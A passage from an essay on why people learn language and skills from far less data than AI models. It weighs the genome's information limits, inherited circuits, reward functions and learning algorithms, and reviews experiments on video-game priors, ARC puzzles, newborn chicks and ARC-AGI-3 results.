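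This comparison counts updates, which may not all add the same amount of information. Pope expects a brain update to accumulate information better than an evolutionary step does. But if each brain update added one bit and each generation of selection added 600 bits, culture would be only 200 times as fast as evolution. The rate of two brain updates a second is also an assumption.

Zador similarly credits human success to culture, which gets around the genomic bottleneck by passing on knowledge outside the genome. Culture could explain why a modern adult knows so much more than a prehistoric one did, but it explains less well why people need fewer words than language models do, because the models also learn from culture.

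### What an egg supplies besides DNA

A fertilised egg contains more than a DNA sequence. Its DNA is wrapped in proteins that leave some stretches open for use and close off others, as Mitchell and Cheney describe. The egg also contains the machinery that reads DNA and makes the proteins it encodes. Some biologists therefore treat the genome as one of several inherited resources, along with the cell, its surroundings and, in some species, culture.

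The size of the genome doesn't measure everything needed to build a brain. A computer program that grew a brain from human DNA would also need rules for how proteins fold and how cells move and divide. An embryo gets those from chemistry and from the cell it starts in. Similarly, the hint in the guessing game, "multiples of some whole number", helps only a player who already knows what a multiple is.

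The machinery that reads the genome doesn't make the idea of inherited parameters workable, because if every animal has the same machinery, there still cannot be more inherited starting points than genomes. To hold more of what evolution learned, the machinery would have to vary between animals, and parents would have to pass on the variations. Zador cites Dolly the cloned sheep as evidence that the genome encodes almost everything an individual inherits. Scientists made her by putting the nucleus of a cell from a white-faced breed into an egg from a black-faced breed, and she had a white face. But that experiment can't show how much the eggs of all sheep have in common, so the shared machinery may still contain information that isn't counted in the genome's size.

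## In what form could the genome pass on help with learning?

The genome is too small to store a trained network's weights, but it could encode other kinds of help: finished circuits, the overall layout of the brain, the rule by which connections change, a timetable for learning, or reward functions, which score outcomes as good or bad. Every brain probably inherits some of each. Researchers disagree about which explains why people need so little data.

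### Ready-made circuits

In a neural network, a ready-made circuit would be a set of weights that does something useful before training starts. Mice seem to be born with one for escaping from birds. A dark patch expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird. As Byrnes explains in *Two subsystems*, cells in the brainstem that detect such patches connect directly to cells that make the mouse run. Mice could not easily learn this from examples, because few would survive enough attacks.

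In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms, and that animals learn quickly because their brains are already highly structured at birth. In *Why AI Needs a Genome* (Nautilus, 2021), he extends this to people, saying that inborn circuits make language much easier to learn.

His group has tested how small a genome could be and still produce a working circuit. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a network with 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, 322 times smaller, stood in for the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, it output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to its weights, rebuilt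 the large one from the small one's outputs, and repeated the cycle. After enough cycles, the rebuilt network recognised 94 per cent of digits with no further training, compared with 10 per cent for random weights and 98 per cent after full training.

At one byte per parameter, this artificial genome takes up about 2 kilobytes. The 7.5 megabytes that Yudkowsky guesses for wiring the brain would hold nearly 4,000 circuits encoded at that size. Real circuits may not compress as well, and the procedure copied what each trained network had learned back into its genome, which evolution can't do. So the experiment shows that a small genome can hold useful wiring, but not that selection would produce such a genome.

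It is less clear that inherited wiring speeds up later learning. On a harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes, the rebuilt network started at 76 per cent. It then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had trained to the same level, so the wiring gave it only a head start.

The results on new tasks were mixed. A network wired for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. But a network wired for the photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data instead of 20. Its early layers, which detect simple visual features, accounted for much of the benefit. Inheriting only the last two layers, which were specialised for the original ten categories, made learning slower than starting from random weights. Inherited wiring seems to help with a new task only if it captures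 something the old and new tasks share.

Nautilus describes another experiment from Zador's laboratory, in which Nikhil Bhattasali gave a network part of the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*. With only about two dozen neurons, it was much faster at learning to swim than a network without the diagram. However, evolution had shaped that wiring for movement, so the result provides little evidence about learning something new.

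### Architecture, learning rule and timetable

A network's architecture is its overall plan, such as how many layers it has and which ones connect. Image-recognition networks often apply the same small detector to every part of a picture, so they don't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. A biological example is the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the human brain, which has 180 distinguishable areas by one count cited in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026). Listing which areas send connections to which others would take 32,220 yes-or-no entries, or about 4 kilobytes.

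Making a brain bigger may take even less information. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) attributes the rapid growth of the human cortex, which became twice the size of a chimpanzee's, to faster multiplication of the cells that produce neurons. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who used to work at Google DeepMind, compares this to adding layers to an artificial network. He told Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that the code for eight layers is hardly longer than the code for three. A change like this could fit into the 32 kilobytes that slow selection might have added since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

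The learning rule, or learning algorithm, takes only a few lines of code in an artificial network. In fruit flies, dopamine changes connections in a learning centre called the mushroom body, so that a fly learns to associate a smell with food or harm. Cells carry out such a rule using proteins. The coding part of an average human gene takes up about 600 bytes, so a rule that needed a hundred genes of its own would take about 60 kilobytes.

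Another reason Byrnes expects a simple rule is that people invented quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything in their ancestors' lives. He thinks a learning algorithm could do that only by relying on very general regularities, for example that patterns recur and that things are often made of other things. He also believes the whole cortex runs roughly one algorithm, with different settings in different places.

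Nobody knows what that algorithm is. Marblestone raises the possibility that each part of the cortex learns to predict any part of its input from any other part, such as sounds from sights. GPT-BERT does a limited form of this when it learns to fill in blanks, whereas most language models only predict the next token.

The timetable corresponds to a curriculum, which is the order in which a network receives its training data, together with a schedule for how fast its weights change. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how infants might learn to follow another person's gaze. In the model, infants are born sensitive to events in which one object sets another moving. Hands often do this, so infants learn to recognise hands from these events. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so an infant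 who can already find faces can then learn which way eyes are pointing. The infant can then use gaze to tell what an adult is attending to. The genome would have to supply only the first cues and the conditions for each later step.

A timetable that gave each of the 180 cortical areas a starting date, an end date and a learning speed, at one byte each, would take only 540 bytes. Even if all these estimates are ten times too low, the architecture, learning rule and timetable together would take less than a megabyte. We therefore can't use the size of the genome to work out which of them matters most.

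### Reward functions

In machine learning, the reward function is often a single line of code. AlphaZero, for example, received +1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing. The score used in pretraining is nearly as simple. Marblestone suspects that evolution's version is much more detailed, with many scoring rules that train different parts of the brain at different ages. One example is thirst, which researchers can produce in rodents by stimulating one particular group of cells.

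Detailed rewards could reduce the amount of data an animal needs to learn, because evolution's own criterion, leaving descendants, gives feedback far too late. An animal can't learn from a mistake that kills it. Hunger, pain, warmth and the enjoyment of play give it feedback many times a day, and each stands in for something that helped its ancestors survive.

Patel suggests that the inheritance might amount to about a thousand lines of reward code. At 50 characters a line, that would be 50 kilobytes. The true size is probably larger, because a rule about spiders also needs a built-in circuit that detects them. When Patel asked how much DNA this would take, Marblestone had no figure.

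The main evidence for Marblestone's view comes from atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into thousands of types by which genes are active in them. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* reviews these atlases. The cortex and cerebellum contain many copies of largely the same types. The greatest variety is deeper in the brain, in areas including the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that controls drives such as hunger. Marblestone's explanation is that inborn circuits require many types of cell, because neurons need distinctive proteins to recognise each other and connect correctly without any learning.

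This suggests where much of the inherited detail is, but not all of it concerns rewards. The brainstem also controls breathing and swallowing, and a single swallow requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order. We can't tell from the number of cell types how much of the detail helps an animal learn.

### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Many of the things people care about, such as exam results and debts, are concepts they learned. The genome can't contain an instruction to connect the neurons for "debt" to a feeling of alarm, because those neurons could be anywhere in the cortex and the concept might never form.

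OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever calls it mysterious how evolution gave people social desires. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, his interview with Patel, he considered whether the genome might do this by pointing to a location in the cortex, since each function usually sits in about the same place in everyone. He rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain can still develop all the usual regions in the other half.

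Byrnes has proposed a mechanism that doesn't depend on location, and Marblestone has adopted it. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem is over 90 per cent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. It starts out producing nothing useful and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and changes much less. Marblestone's example of a spider shows how they could interact:

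1. A small dark shape skitters across a child's arm. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the steering subsystem, responds to the shape and movement without any concept of a spider. The child flinches, and the steering subsystem sends out a negative reward.
2. A group of neurons in the learning subsystem, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor, receives a signal that the flinch has happened. These neurons learn to predict flinches slightly in advance, using activity in the cortex. Connections that help the prediction grow stronger, and the others weaken.
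3. Meanwhile the cortex learns what spiders are from seeing them, looking at picture books and hearing people talk. Some of its neurons become active for spiders in any form. Because these neurons are often active just before a flinch, the Thought Assessor comes to rely on them.
4. Someone tells the child, "There's a spider on your back." The superior colliculus detects nothing, but the word activates the spider neurons in the cortex. The Thought Assessor predicts a flinch, and this prediction can set off the inborn alarm.

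The mechanism works because the reflex depends on a few crude features of shape and movement, while the predictor can use any concept the child has learned. The genome needs to specify only the reflex and a predictor for it. Experience then determines which neurons the predictor relies on.

In this way, evolution can direct learning about things that no ancestor met. Marblestone's example is the shame he would feel if he misdescribed a famous scientist's theory on a podcast. The steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist or a podcast, but it may have simple cues for friendliness and status, and predictors trained on those cues could come to respond to "famous scientist". Byrnes suggests that the brain has hundreds or thousands of such predictors.

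Songbirds provide some of the best evidence for part of this account. As Marblestone describes in Asterisk, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to or further from the memorised song. The genome does not contain the older bird's particular song, so the young bird's reward must depend on something it has learned. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of the mushroom body. This suggests that even a small brain can train many predictors separately.

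Neither case shows a Thought Assessor working as Byrnes proposes. He expects most Thought Assessors to be in and around the striatum, but Marblestone says testing the details would probably require large brain-mapping projects.

The mechanism explains how people come to care about new things better than it explains how they learn from so few words. It could still somewhat reduce the data they need by directing their attention. Byrnes cites evidence that the brainstem draws newborns' attention to faces and speech, which would make each hour of a child's experience more useful for learning language. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

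### Emotions as a value function

Sutskever suggests that emotions act as a value function, which estimates how well things are likely to turn out, whereas a reward function scores what has happened. A chess player who loses a queen for nothing knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Similarly, a teenager learning to drive can feel that a turn is going badly before hitting the kerb.

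Sutskever contrasts this with a common way of training language models to solve problems. The model may take thousands of steps before it receives a grade, and it learns nothing until then. With a good value function, it could detect a dead end partway through and learn from it immediately. In Byrnes's scheme, a Thought Assessor that predicts overall reward would serve as the value function.

To show how much people depend on emotions, Sutskever recalls reading about someone who stopped feeling them after brain damage. This person still spoke well and did fine on tests, but took hours to choose socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever doesn't name the patient, but the person he describes closely resembles EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Damasio later called him "Elliot" in his book *Descartes' Error*.

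A brain tumour and the operation to remove it damaged the lower and inner parts of both of EVR's frontal lobes. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests. But he lost his job, went bankrupt after a bad business venture, and could spend hours comparing restaurants without choosing one. Damasio found that topics that had once stirred strong feelings in EVR no longer did.

EVR's case supports the idea that people need emotions to make good decisions. It is weaker evidence that evolution hardwired a value function, because the damage was in the cortex, which Byrnes thinks has to learn everything it does. The damage may have cut the connection between EVR's knowledge and his inborn reactions while leaving both largely intact. It also happened in adulthood, after he had learned most of what he knew, so his case doesn't show how emotions affect the speed of learning.

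Sutskever expects a value function to make training more efficient, but thinks a model could learn the same things without one, only more slowly. He thinks a more basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people do, and he doesn't claim that emotions explain the whole gap between people and machines.

### Rewards, algorithm or wiring

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes Byrnes as attributing people's sample efficiency to a better learning algorithm. In the comments, Byrnes says the essay gets his argument about teenage drivers wrong, but he confirms that he thinks the brain's algorithms need much less data than today's neural networks.

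In his essays, Byrnes attributes intelligence mostly to the learning subsystem. He considers most human drives unnecessary for it, since some people without the usual social instincts still understand the world well. He makes an exception for a few drives that may be needed early in life, such as curiosity and an interest in faces and speech. Marblestone builds on Byrnes's mechanism but gives rewards a larger role than Byrnes does in explaining why people learn efficiently.

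Byrnes points out that the part of the brain containing the cortex and striatum makes up 87 per cent of a human brain, 79 per cent of a chimpanzee's and 22 per cent of a frog's. These figures fit his view, but they would be equally consistent with larger networks learning better without any special algorithm. Sutskever also leans towards thinking that people have a better way of learning, because they learn mathematics and programming well although evolution could not have prepared them for either.

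Byrnes disagrees with Zador mainly about the cortex and cerebellum. Both accept that animals are born with working circuits, but Byrnes complains that Zador treats the brain as a single system and overlooks how different its parts may be. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, and Byrnes argues that their detailed connections are probably random. Even genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a similar structure. If the signals are mixed differently in each animal, the genome can't specify in advance what they mean, so the cells that receive them have to learn it.

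Studying newborns should settle some of this, because Byrnes is wrong about the cortex if it already does something useful at birth. He cites researchers who find that it doesn't yet control a newborn's movements, but he admits that such evidence is hard to interpret. A three-month-old has already been awake for about four million seconds, and learning may begin in the womb. It is also hard to tell which part of the brain is responsible when a young baby does something clever.

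Zador's case is strongest for animals such as spiders and bees, which do complicated things with little practice. It is weaker for human language, where inherited wiring would have to speed up later learning, which it sometimes failed to do in his group's experiments. Marblestone can cite the cell atlases and a plausible mechanism, but he calls his emphasis on rewards a hunch. The review of the atlases isn't an independent test of that hunch, since it credits Byrnes with inspiring its division of the brain. None of the three has shown that the inheritance he favours would let a network learn a language from a few hundred million words.

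## Do people learn fast because of inherited knowledge or because of a better way of learning?

If people learn quickly because of what they already know, preventing them from using that knowledge should slow their learning, and building it into a machine should help the machine learn faster. Researchers have tested both predictions. They have also compared machines with newborn animals, which have had almost no time to learn.

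### Hiding familiar cues from people

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, and takes a key to a door. Players knew to use the arrow keys, but nobody told them the goal. The researchers then redrew the game to hide various cues while keeping its layout and rules. A different group of 120 people played each version.

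| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
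| All the cues about objects hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

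The redrawn games might have been harder to make out, so Dubey and colleagues tested a learning program on a smaller game of the same kind. The program earned extra reward for exploring and started with no knowledge of ladders or monsters. It needed about four million actions whether or not the objects looked familiar. It needed nearly twice as many only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this slowdown to the design of the program's network, which applies the same detectors all over the screen and so treats similar patterns as similar things.

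Prior knowledge therefore explains much of people's speed in this game, but probably not all of it. On the small game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the familiar pictures and 6,500 without them, and the program needed 600 times as many as that. On the larger game, 20 minutes at the same pace would be about 60,000 actions, and the program couldn't solve that game at all. The rest of people's advantage could come from a better way of learning, or from knowledge the redrawing left intact, such as that things fall down, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they struggled to finish the game themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. The program also used an algorithm from 2017, and later programs that practise in a learned simulation need much less experience.

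The players were adults, so the experiment can't show where their knowledge came from. They must have learned that keys open doors. The expectation that the world contains separate objects is more likely to be inherited, because babies seem to have it by two months, whereas they don't recognise particular objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that the knowledge children acquire earliest was also the most useful in the game.

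That pattern is weaker than it looks, because the versions with the larger effects hid two cues at once. Turning objects into plain blocks added 2.5 minutes, and surrounding the blocks with decoys added another 3.4. Disguising the surfaces added 2.9 minutes, and making them all look different added another 2.9. Counted separately, the four cues mattered about equally. A two-month-old has also had many hours to learn about objects by watching them.

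Prior knowledge can also make people do worse, as the hint did in the guessing game. In another small game, a robot could walk to a princess or find rewards hidden in empty space. Thirty people headed straight for the princess, which ended the game. A program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Building knowledge into a machine

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) took the opposite approach. Its program, EMPA, has a built-in assumption that a game contains objects, some of which move by themselves, chase or flee, and affect one another on contact. EMPA infers the rules that best explain what has happened so far, then plans its moves by simulating the game under those rules. When the effect of contact between two kinds of object is unknown, it plans moves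 to find out.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Every object was a plain coloured block, so neither EMPA nor the people could rely on pictures of keys or monsters. Players scored higher for completing more levels in fewer actions. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and did better than people on about two-thirds of them. Double DQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People touched a deadly object a handful of times before avoiding it, while Double DQN often did so hundreds or thousands of times.

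EMPA's starting knowledge works like the hint in the guessing game. It limits a game with ten kinds of object to about 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible sets of rules. 125 yes-or-no answers are enough to single one out, and a few hundred moves can easily provide that many. Double DQN has no such list and has to learn from the screen that there are objects at all.

But EMPA's knowledge matched the test unusually well. It described games in a subset of the language programmers had used to write them, and it received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. Tsividis and colleagues say it's unclear how well the approach would work in a world that fits its assumptions less closely.

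The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because EMPA and Double DQN learn in different ways. When the researchers made EMPA explore at random but left its knowledge of possible rules intact, it failed on many games, about as often as Double DQN. Its speed depended on using that knowledge to choose informative experiments. And because the researchers wrote EMPA's assumptions by hand, its success isn't evidence of how people acquire their own. Tsividis and colleagues credit "evolution, development and culture" but don't estimate how much each contributes.

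Knowledge that is much less specific can help too. ARC is a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another, for example by reflecting a shape or letting it fall. The solver sees two to four examples and must apply the rule to a new grid. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, trained a network with only 18 million parameters on 400 of these puzzles, with about a thousand extra computer-generated examples of each. The network then trained for about a minute on each new puzzle's examples, and solved 54.5 per cent of the new puzzles. A combination of two networks solved 60.4 per cent, compared with 60.2 per cent for the average person.

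The researchers designed the network to treat each grid as a picture, in which neighbouring squares belong together and a shape stays the same when it moves or grows. With these features and training on earlier puzzles, the network solved 54.5 per cent of the puzzles. It solved about 27 per cent without the features and 26 per cent without the training, so the built-in structure and the experience with earlier puzzles were about equally important.

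We can't divide a person's score in the same way, because every adult who tries ARC has both an inherited visual system and decades of using it. The match with people also holds only for the first set of puzzles. On a harder set, the combined networks solved 11 per cent, while the best human score was 100 per cent. The network had also trained on 400,000 pairs of grids, which the people had not.

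### Learners with no childhood

Newborn chicks are a cleaner test of inheritance. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) builds on an experiment in which chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one, turning through a range of 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on the first thing they see, meaning they become attached to it. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object at all 11 new angles. Recognising it was difficult because turning an object could change its appearance more than swapping it for the other one.

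Pandey and colleagues recreated the chambers in a video game engine and recorded up to 80,000 images from the viewpoint of a virtual animal moving through them. They used these images to train vision transformers, networks that process pictures much as language models process text. The networks started with random weights and no knowledge of objects. They learned to give similar internal descriptions to images recorded less than a third of a second apart, since these usually show the same thing. After training on all 80,000 images, the networks recognised the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks did. Networks trained on fewer images did worse, and untrained networks did worst.

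The amount of experience was probably similar too. At ten images a second, 80,000 images take just over two hours to see. The researchers estimate that a newborn awake half the time sees about 430,000 images a day, or three million in the first week. But the networks went through their images 100 times, for eight million exposures in total. Nobody knows how few views the chicks would have needed, because their tests began only after a week.

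Matching the chicks at this one ability doesn't require inherited knowledge of objects or a better learning algorithm than ordinary neural networks have. Chicks may still have either or both. A chick might hatch already expecting objects to keep their shape, while the network learns this from the images. Some built-in structure does seem to help, because convolutional networks, which assume that neighbouring parts of a picture belong together, beat the transformers by 7 per cent.

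The test was also easier for the networks because they got labels, which chicks don't. To find out what each network had learned, the researchers trained a small classifier on top of it, using labelled pictures of both objects. The networks did about as well as the chicks even when these pictures showed the objects from only one range of angles. A version without any labels did better than guessing. But the chicks could choose where to look, while the networks learned from a fixed recording. Matching a chick is also only weak evidence about what a general intelligence needs, because chicks never learn abstract subjects such as algebra.

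### Skills that no ancestor practised

Sutskever thinks the best evidence for a better learning algorithm comes from skills too new for evolution to have prepared us for. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he accepted that evolution may explain why people see, hear and move so well. He recalled that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having spent most of his life in his parents' house. Our ancestors needed good eyesight and agile bodies for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution had time to build in much of what these skills require. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that. If people also learn them quickly and reliably, he argued, the reason is probably something more fundamental than a complicated prior.

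*In the long run, only the fundamentals matter*, a 2024 essay by a former OpenAI researcher, had already extended this argument to language. Estimates of when language began range from 50,000 to two million years ago. At the rates of one to 600 bits per generation discussed earlier, selection could have added between 250 bytes and 150 kilobytes of information in 50,000 years, or between 10 kilobytes and 6 megabytes in two million years. The essay concludes that children probably learn language with a more general ability that is older than language. It also suggests that humans evolved fewer ready-made skills in exchange for more flexibility. A foal walks within about an hour of birth, while a child takes a year but can go on to learn skating or ballet.

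The usual reply, which the essay attributes to the AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun, is that people learn new skills by combining old abilities. Mathematics can draw on a sense of quantity and space, and programming on language and planning. The platform game is direct evidence that a new skill can depend heavily on older knowledge. No ancestor played one, yet people finished it in under two minutes, and hiding what they recognised made them 11 times slower. People also invented algebra and programming languages, and kept the versions that other people could learn, so both should suit human brains unusually well.

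Nobody has managed to hide the familiar cues in algebra, so we don't know how much of people's ability to learn it depends on older knowledge. The essay objects that a collection of old abilities could hardly produce the theory of relativity. That objection is fair if the abilities are narrow, such as recognising faces, but weaker if they include broad expectations, such as that a few causes explain many events or that a rule that worked in one case will work in others.

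But a prior that broad is hard to tell apart from a better learning algorithm. An engineer could program a preference for simple explanations as a starting assumption or as part of the rule that changes the connections, and the learner might behave the same either way. Sutskever's argument is strongest against the claim that people inherit a long list of specific facts. If what they inherit is short and general, he and his critics may be describing the same thing.

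The essay proposes one way to distinguish inherited knowledge from a better way of learning, which is to look at how fast skill grows with data. It says that only the learning procedure changes this rate, while inherited weights give a learner a head start and a better architecture multiplies its performance by a constant. The experiments by Zador's group only partly fit this, because inherited wiring sometimes gave a network just a head start but in other cases also helped it learn a related task faster.

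### What each further skill costs

Patel's second argument, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, is that a pretrained model needs vastly more practice than a person to learn a new skill. If pretraining on trillions of tokens made up for the evolution a network missed, as his opponents claim, the model should be able to learn its next skill with as little practice as an educated person. But a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. Similarly, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm in a few hours, but millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complicated, open-ended work.

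The argument is good because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts evolution's data. However, companies may train a model on a skill more than the skill requires, because they want a product that works reliably for millions of customers and extra training costs little compared with the revenue. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who practises for 100. Both do well, but he expects the second to have the better career. He thinks today's models resemble the first student, because their developers train them on every problem they can find. That would explain why models generalise poorly, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have learned from less training.

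A fairer test is to give a trained model something new without training it further, so that it can learn only from its prompt, through the in-context learning mentioned earlier. ARC works this way when a language model receives the two to four examples as text. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, the leading models now solve 98.5 per cent of puzzles of the original type. But those puzzles have been public since 2019, so developers have had years to train on similar ones.

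ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from the same organisation, is closer to what Patel has in mind. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with the second-best of ten people who had never seen the game, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A player who needs ten times as many actions as that person scores 1 per cent. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, and all leading models scored below 1 per cent.

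At first the models' prior knowledge hindered them. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that they kept mistaking the new games for Tetris, Frogger and other classics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. This fits the view in *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter* that learning from a prompt is only quick pattern-matching against past experience, and that neither larger models nor more reinforcement learning would fix the underlying weakness.

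Part of the problem was memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but with the official settings it could not get past the first level of one of these games. It finished all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

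GPT-6 Astra then did better than most people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9 per cent when the system kept its reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97 per cent.

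Astra did this in much the same way as EMPA, by turning each game into a compact set of rules and planning with them. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had older models do this explicitly, by writing each game's rules as a program, testing it against what happened and using it to plan. The models scored about 99 per cent on the public games without any change to their weights. Unlike EMPA, they weren't given a list of objects or a language for describing games. A model can evidently acquire from training data the kind of knowledge that Tsividis's team had to write by hand, though much of that data comes from people, whose brains are a product of evolution.

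Patel's second argument no longer holds for small games, because a pretrained model can learn a new one from no more experience than a person needs. The result doesn't show that the model learns as people do, because the score ignores how much computing it does between actions, and nobody outside the companies knows how many similar games it practised on in training. The games are also short, whereas Patel's examples are skills such as operating a robot or doing professional work, which people build up over hours or years and then keep. A model loses what it learned about a new game when the session ends, unless someone saves its notes or trains it further, and Patel's figures still count against that further training.

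## Why is it hard to find out what evolution learned and copy it?

Evolution produced a brain that becomes generally intelligent after a few hundred million words. To build a machine that does the same, engineers could study the brain until they understand its method, or search for a method of their own. The human example shows that such a method exists, but not how hard it is to find.

### Dynomight's argument

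Dynomight's reasoning about the limited supply of text goes roughly like this:

1. Developers already train language models on nearly all the text there is, so progress could falter when the text runs out.
2. People acquire excellent language and reasoning from far less text.
3. They do so with brains shaped by evolution, which had an enormous amount of data and computation of its own.
4. That data and computation will be very hard to copy.
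5. So the fact that people need little text doesn't show that engineers can build a machine that needs equally little.

Optimists think engineers can get the benefit of evolution's data without copying it. The essay raises the question of whether, since people must be using some learning algorithm, "isn't it possible to build an AI using the same tricks?" It is possible in principle, but knowing that such an algorithm exists doesn't tell engineers what it is.

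The essay represents intelligence as the area of a rectangle whose sides are the amount of data and the quality of the learning method. A person with one lifetime of data can match a model trained on trillions of tokens if the person's method is much better. In this picture, evolution's data went into improving the method. Dynomight told a reader to treat the two sides as "vibes" scales, so we can't use the drawing to work out how much better the human method is.

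### Reading the genome

Reading the letters of a genome is now much easier and faster than working out what they do. The first human genome cost about $3 billion, or a dollar per base pair, and Marblestone told Patel that the price then fell about a millionfold in ten years. But *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (Lancaster, 2024) describes how genetic changes gave the human brain its distinctive structure and abilities as an open question.

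One reason is that genes affect the brain only through development. No stretch of DNA describes a particular piece of the cortex. Changing one letter of DNA may alter a protein or when a cell makes it. That affects how the cell grows and which neighbours it connects to, and the effect on learning may not appear until years later. To predict that effect from the DNA, a biologist would have to follow every step in between.

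Another reason is that most effects are small. Hledík and colleagues note that many positions in the genome often influence a trait slightly. Suppose half the population carries a variant that raises IQ by 0.3 points. A study would need about 40,000 people to distinguish this effect from chance, and about 300,000 to pass the stricter threshold that geneticists use when they test a million variants at once. Even then, the result wouldn't show whether the variant affects learning directly or raises IQ in some other way, such as by improving eyesight or health.

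These studies also detect only differences between people, so they miss what nearly everyone shares. That probably includes whatever lets every healthy child learn a language.

Comparing humans with chimpanzees avoids this problem, and it is also the basis of an objection to Dynomight. The two lineages split only six or seven million years ago. Marblestone says a tiny number of genes accounts for the differences, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* adds that researchers have looked for major new human mutations without success. If evolution added so little, biologists might be able to list the changes and identify the important ones.

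The list is long, however. The two genomes are about 99 per cent similar but still differ at some 32 million positions. Under the slow limit on selection described earlier, those differences could contain only about 260,000 bits of useful information. Hawks, in *Did two pulses of evolution supercharge human cognition?*, points out that nobody knows how most genetic changes affect traits, or whether they do at all. Some changes can also matter only in combination, and 32 million positions make 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> pairs.

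Researchers can narrow the search by starting with the DNA that changed fastest. UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025) describes work on human accelerated regions, which have changed ten times faster than biologists would expect in other mammals. Yin Shen's team studied what these regions do in neurons grown from human and chimpanzee cells. Such experiments can connect a piece of DNA to the way a neuron develops, but that is still far from explaining how a child learns.

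Looking for a few new brain proteins probably won't work either. *Complexity constrains evolution of human brain genes* (2006) reports that the thousands of genes active in the brain have changed more slowly since the split from chimpanzees. It suggests that these genes interact with so many others that most changes would do harm. Those interactions also make it hard to work out what any one gene contributes.

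Even a complete list of the human additions would give engineers only part of what they need, because those additions modify a primate brain that already learns well. The objection still helps identify what engineers lack. If the human addition is mostly more neurons, they can imitate it by making networks larger, and the missing part is something that people share with chimpanzees, and perhaps with mice.

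### From a wiring map to a learning rule

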